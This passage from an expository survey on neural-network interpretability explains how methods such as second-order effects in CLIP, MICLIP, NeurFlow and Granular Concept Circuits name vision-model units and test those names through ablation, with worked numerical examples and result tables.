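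This network divides an image into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch, plus one more list that becomes the output. Neuron $n$ adds a fixed direction $w_n$ to each list, multiplied by its activation $p_i$ there. Attention heads in later layers then copy information from all the lists to the output list, giving list $i$ a weight $a_i^h$. The neuron's *second-order effect* on image $I$ is the total that arrives this way:

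$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_h \sum_i p_i(I)\,a_i^h(I)\; P\,W^h w_n$$

where $h$ runs over the later attention heads, $W^h$ describes how head $h$ transforms what it copies, and $P$ converts the result into CLIP's embedding space.

Suppose there is one later head and the neuron's activations on three patches are 2, 0 and 1. If the head's weights on those patches are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the effect is 1.2 times a fixed vector. If the head instead puts all its weight on the second patch, the effect is zero, although the neuron's activations have not changed. An agreement score would be the same in both cases.

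Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in one layer with their averages, and CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6 per cent. When they replaced the activations themselves, accuracy fell only to 52.3 per cent, because later layers could compensate. The first result shows how much information the second-order effects normally carry, but the second is a better guide to what would happen if the neurons were missing.

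Each neuron's effect was large for less than 2 per cent of images and lay mostly along one direction. CLIP puts images and texts in the same space, so Gandelsman and colleagues could write that direction as a weighted sum of text embeddings, chosen from a list such as the 30,000 most common words. One neuron's strongest words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", while another's included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cirrus".

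Because many neurons combined unrelated concepts, Gandelsman and colleagues could test the descriptions by generating pictures containing things that share neurons with a wrong class. CLIP often misclassified these pictures. Mu and Andreas did something similar when they pasted an igloo into a corridor, but here the words describing each neuron come from its effect on the output.

### Learning from inputs and predictions together

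Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MICLIP*, extend this idea to models whose outputs are not in CLIP's space. MICLIP takes a vision model, 100,000 ImageNet images and a frozen copy of CLIP, and works as follows:

1. Run the images through the model and record a layer's activations and the predicted class for each image.
2. Train a linear map from the activations to CLIP's embedding space. One part of the training objective pulls the result towards CLIP's embedding of the image, and the other towards its embedding of the predicted class name.
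3. To label a unit, pass a list of activations through the map in which only that unit is non-zero, and find the concept with the closest embedding.

MICLIP named all 1,000 output units of a ResNet-50 correctly, while CLIP-Dissect named 95.6 per cent correctly. MICLIP's perfect score is unsurprising, because its training objective uses the predicted class, which is the output unit with the highest activation.

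The interventions are more informative. For each ImageNet class, Shi and colleagues took the five units that each method matched most closely to that class, set them to zero, and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | ResNet-50 neurons | ViT-B/16 neurons | ViT-B/16 sparse-autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | −2.95 | −0.37 | −4.03 |
| CLIP-Dissect | −12.31 | −0.04 | −27.78 |
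| MICLIP | −17.24 | −0.04 | −32.04 |

CLIP-Dissect uses no information about the output, but the units it picked had a large effect in two of the three columns. Its labels are therefore useful for deciding which units to test, and adding the predictions gave a moderate improvement. Neurons of the vision transformer had hardly any effect, whichever method in the table picked them. The choice of unit made a much bigger difference there than the choice between CLIP-Dissect and MICLIP.

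Shi and colleagues argue that combining inputs and predictions is essential, but their results are mixed, and the combination is a compromise between using either one alone. On ResNet-50 neurons, a version trained only on predictions did slightly better than the full method, with a loss of 17.98 points. On textures not covered in training, a version trained only on images had larger effects in the right direction than the full method.

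MICLIP also learns from correlations with the output and intervenes only afterwards. If rulers and irregular borders usually occur together, the map could associate a ruler unit with "malignant" even in a network that ignores the unit. The interventions could catch this error, but a reader could not detect it from the label alone.

### Following connections from layer to layer

The methods above relate a unit to the output. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, instead trace how units in one layer shape units in the next. NeurFlow takes a trained classifier and images of one class, cuts the images into patches of various sizes, and builds a tree downwards from the class's output unit:

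1. For a given neuron, find the 50 patches that activate it most.
2. Score each neuron in the layer below by its influence on the given neuron over these patches. The score is an integrated gradient, which adds up the effect of small increases as the lower neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value.
3. Keep the 16 neurons with the largest scores, positive or negative, and repeat the procedure for each of them.
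4. Divide each neuron's patches into groups with similar activations, and put neurons together if they share a similar group of patches.
5. Give each connection a weight, and add up the weights between groups of neurons.

The weight of a connection is the neuron's score divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the scores. If three neurons score 6, 3 and −1, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1. Unlike an agreement score, a weight shows by its sign whether one unit excites or suppresses another.

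Cao and colleagues tested the selection by switching off the chosen neurons in ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, accuracy on the class fell almost to zero, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. Random neurons are an easy baseline to beat, but the scores also predicted how much a neuron's top patches would change when the researchers removed single neurons from the layer below, with correlations above 0.6 in every layer.

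For pictures that ResNet-50 wrongly classified as bees, the method found groups of neurons for pink petals and green backgrounds. Switching off either group changed the prediction, while switching off random neurons hardly affected it. Earlier work had found that the word "flower" was common in captions of such pictures, but this was only a correlation.

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start from a single image and work upwards. Their starting points are units whose activation on the image is in the top 1 per cent of their activations over the dataset. The method sets one such unit to zero and records how far each unit $j$ in the next layer falls. With $a_j$ for the activation before and $\hat a_j$ for the activation after, the sensitivity score is

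$$S_j = \frac{\max(0,\, a_j - \hat a_j)}{\sum_i \max(0,\, a_i - \hat a_i)}$$

If two units fall by 4 and 1 and a third rises by 2, the three scores are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The method therefore leaves out connections through which one unit suppresses another.

A link must also pass a second test, which measures what share of the lower unit's top images are also top images of the upper unit. If both scores are high enough, the method adds the link and repeats the search from the upper unit until it finds no more links. The linked units, which span several layers, form a *circuit*. One image typically gives more than one circuit. An image of a scoreboard, for example, gave 17, including circuits for sky, flags and a clock.

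The second test is meant to remove links between units with unrelated meanings, but it may also remove real links. For example, an aeroplane unit could depend on a wheel unit whose top images are mostly cars, and the test might remove that link.

For each of 100 ImageNet images, Kwon and colleagues switched off all the units in the image's circuits. In ResNet-50, this lowered the average class score, before conversion to a probability, from 17.17 to 6.41. Switching off the same number of units outside the circuits lowered it only to 16.12, and switching off random units lowered it to 15.66. The circuits start from units that are unusually active on the image, so removing them takes away more activation than removing random units would. Equally active units outside the circuits would be a fairer comparison.

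### Where the names come from

All these methods use information that agreement scores lack, but each still needs a source of words.

| Method | Evidence from inside the network | Source of the names |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation of labelled units | Change in the output without the unit | Labelled images or a segmentation model |
| VocabProj and TokenChange | Tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses | The model's own tokens, summarised by GPT-4o mini |
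| Second-order effects | Contribution through later attention heads | A word list, embedded by CLIP's own text network |
| MICLIP | Correlation with the predicted class | A word list, embedded by a separate CLIP |
| NeurFlow | Influence between groups in neighbouring layers | GPT-4o, from image patches |
| Granular Concept Circuits | Fall in the next layer without the unit | People, from top images |

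VocabProj, TokenChange and second-order effects depend least on outside help, because they are used on models that already connect their internal states to text. The word list or the summarising model can still distort a description, but the network's own weights link the unit to the words. An ordinary image classifier links its units only to its class names, so a method that labels a hidden unit "snow" must get the word elsewhere.

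Ablation answers the objection that the network may not use a unit. NeurFlow and Granular Concept Circuits partly answer the objection that labels omit relations between units, because they show which units influence which, but not what calculation the units carry out together. None of the methods removes the worry about human words. NeurFlow's names are based on the patches that activate neurons most, the same kind of evidence that misled researchers about BERT.

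A unit's name and its effect therefore need separate tests. If switching off the "ruler" unit changes the malignancy ratings, the network uses that unit. But if the unit also responds to pen marks on the skin, this test can't show whether the network relies on rulers or pen marks. Photographs with a ruler but no pen marks, and with pen marks but no ruler, would show which it uses.
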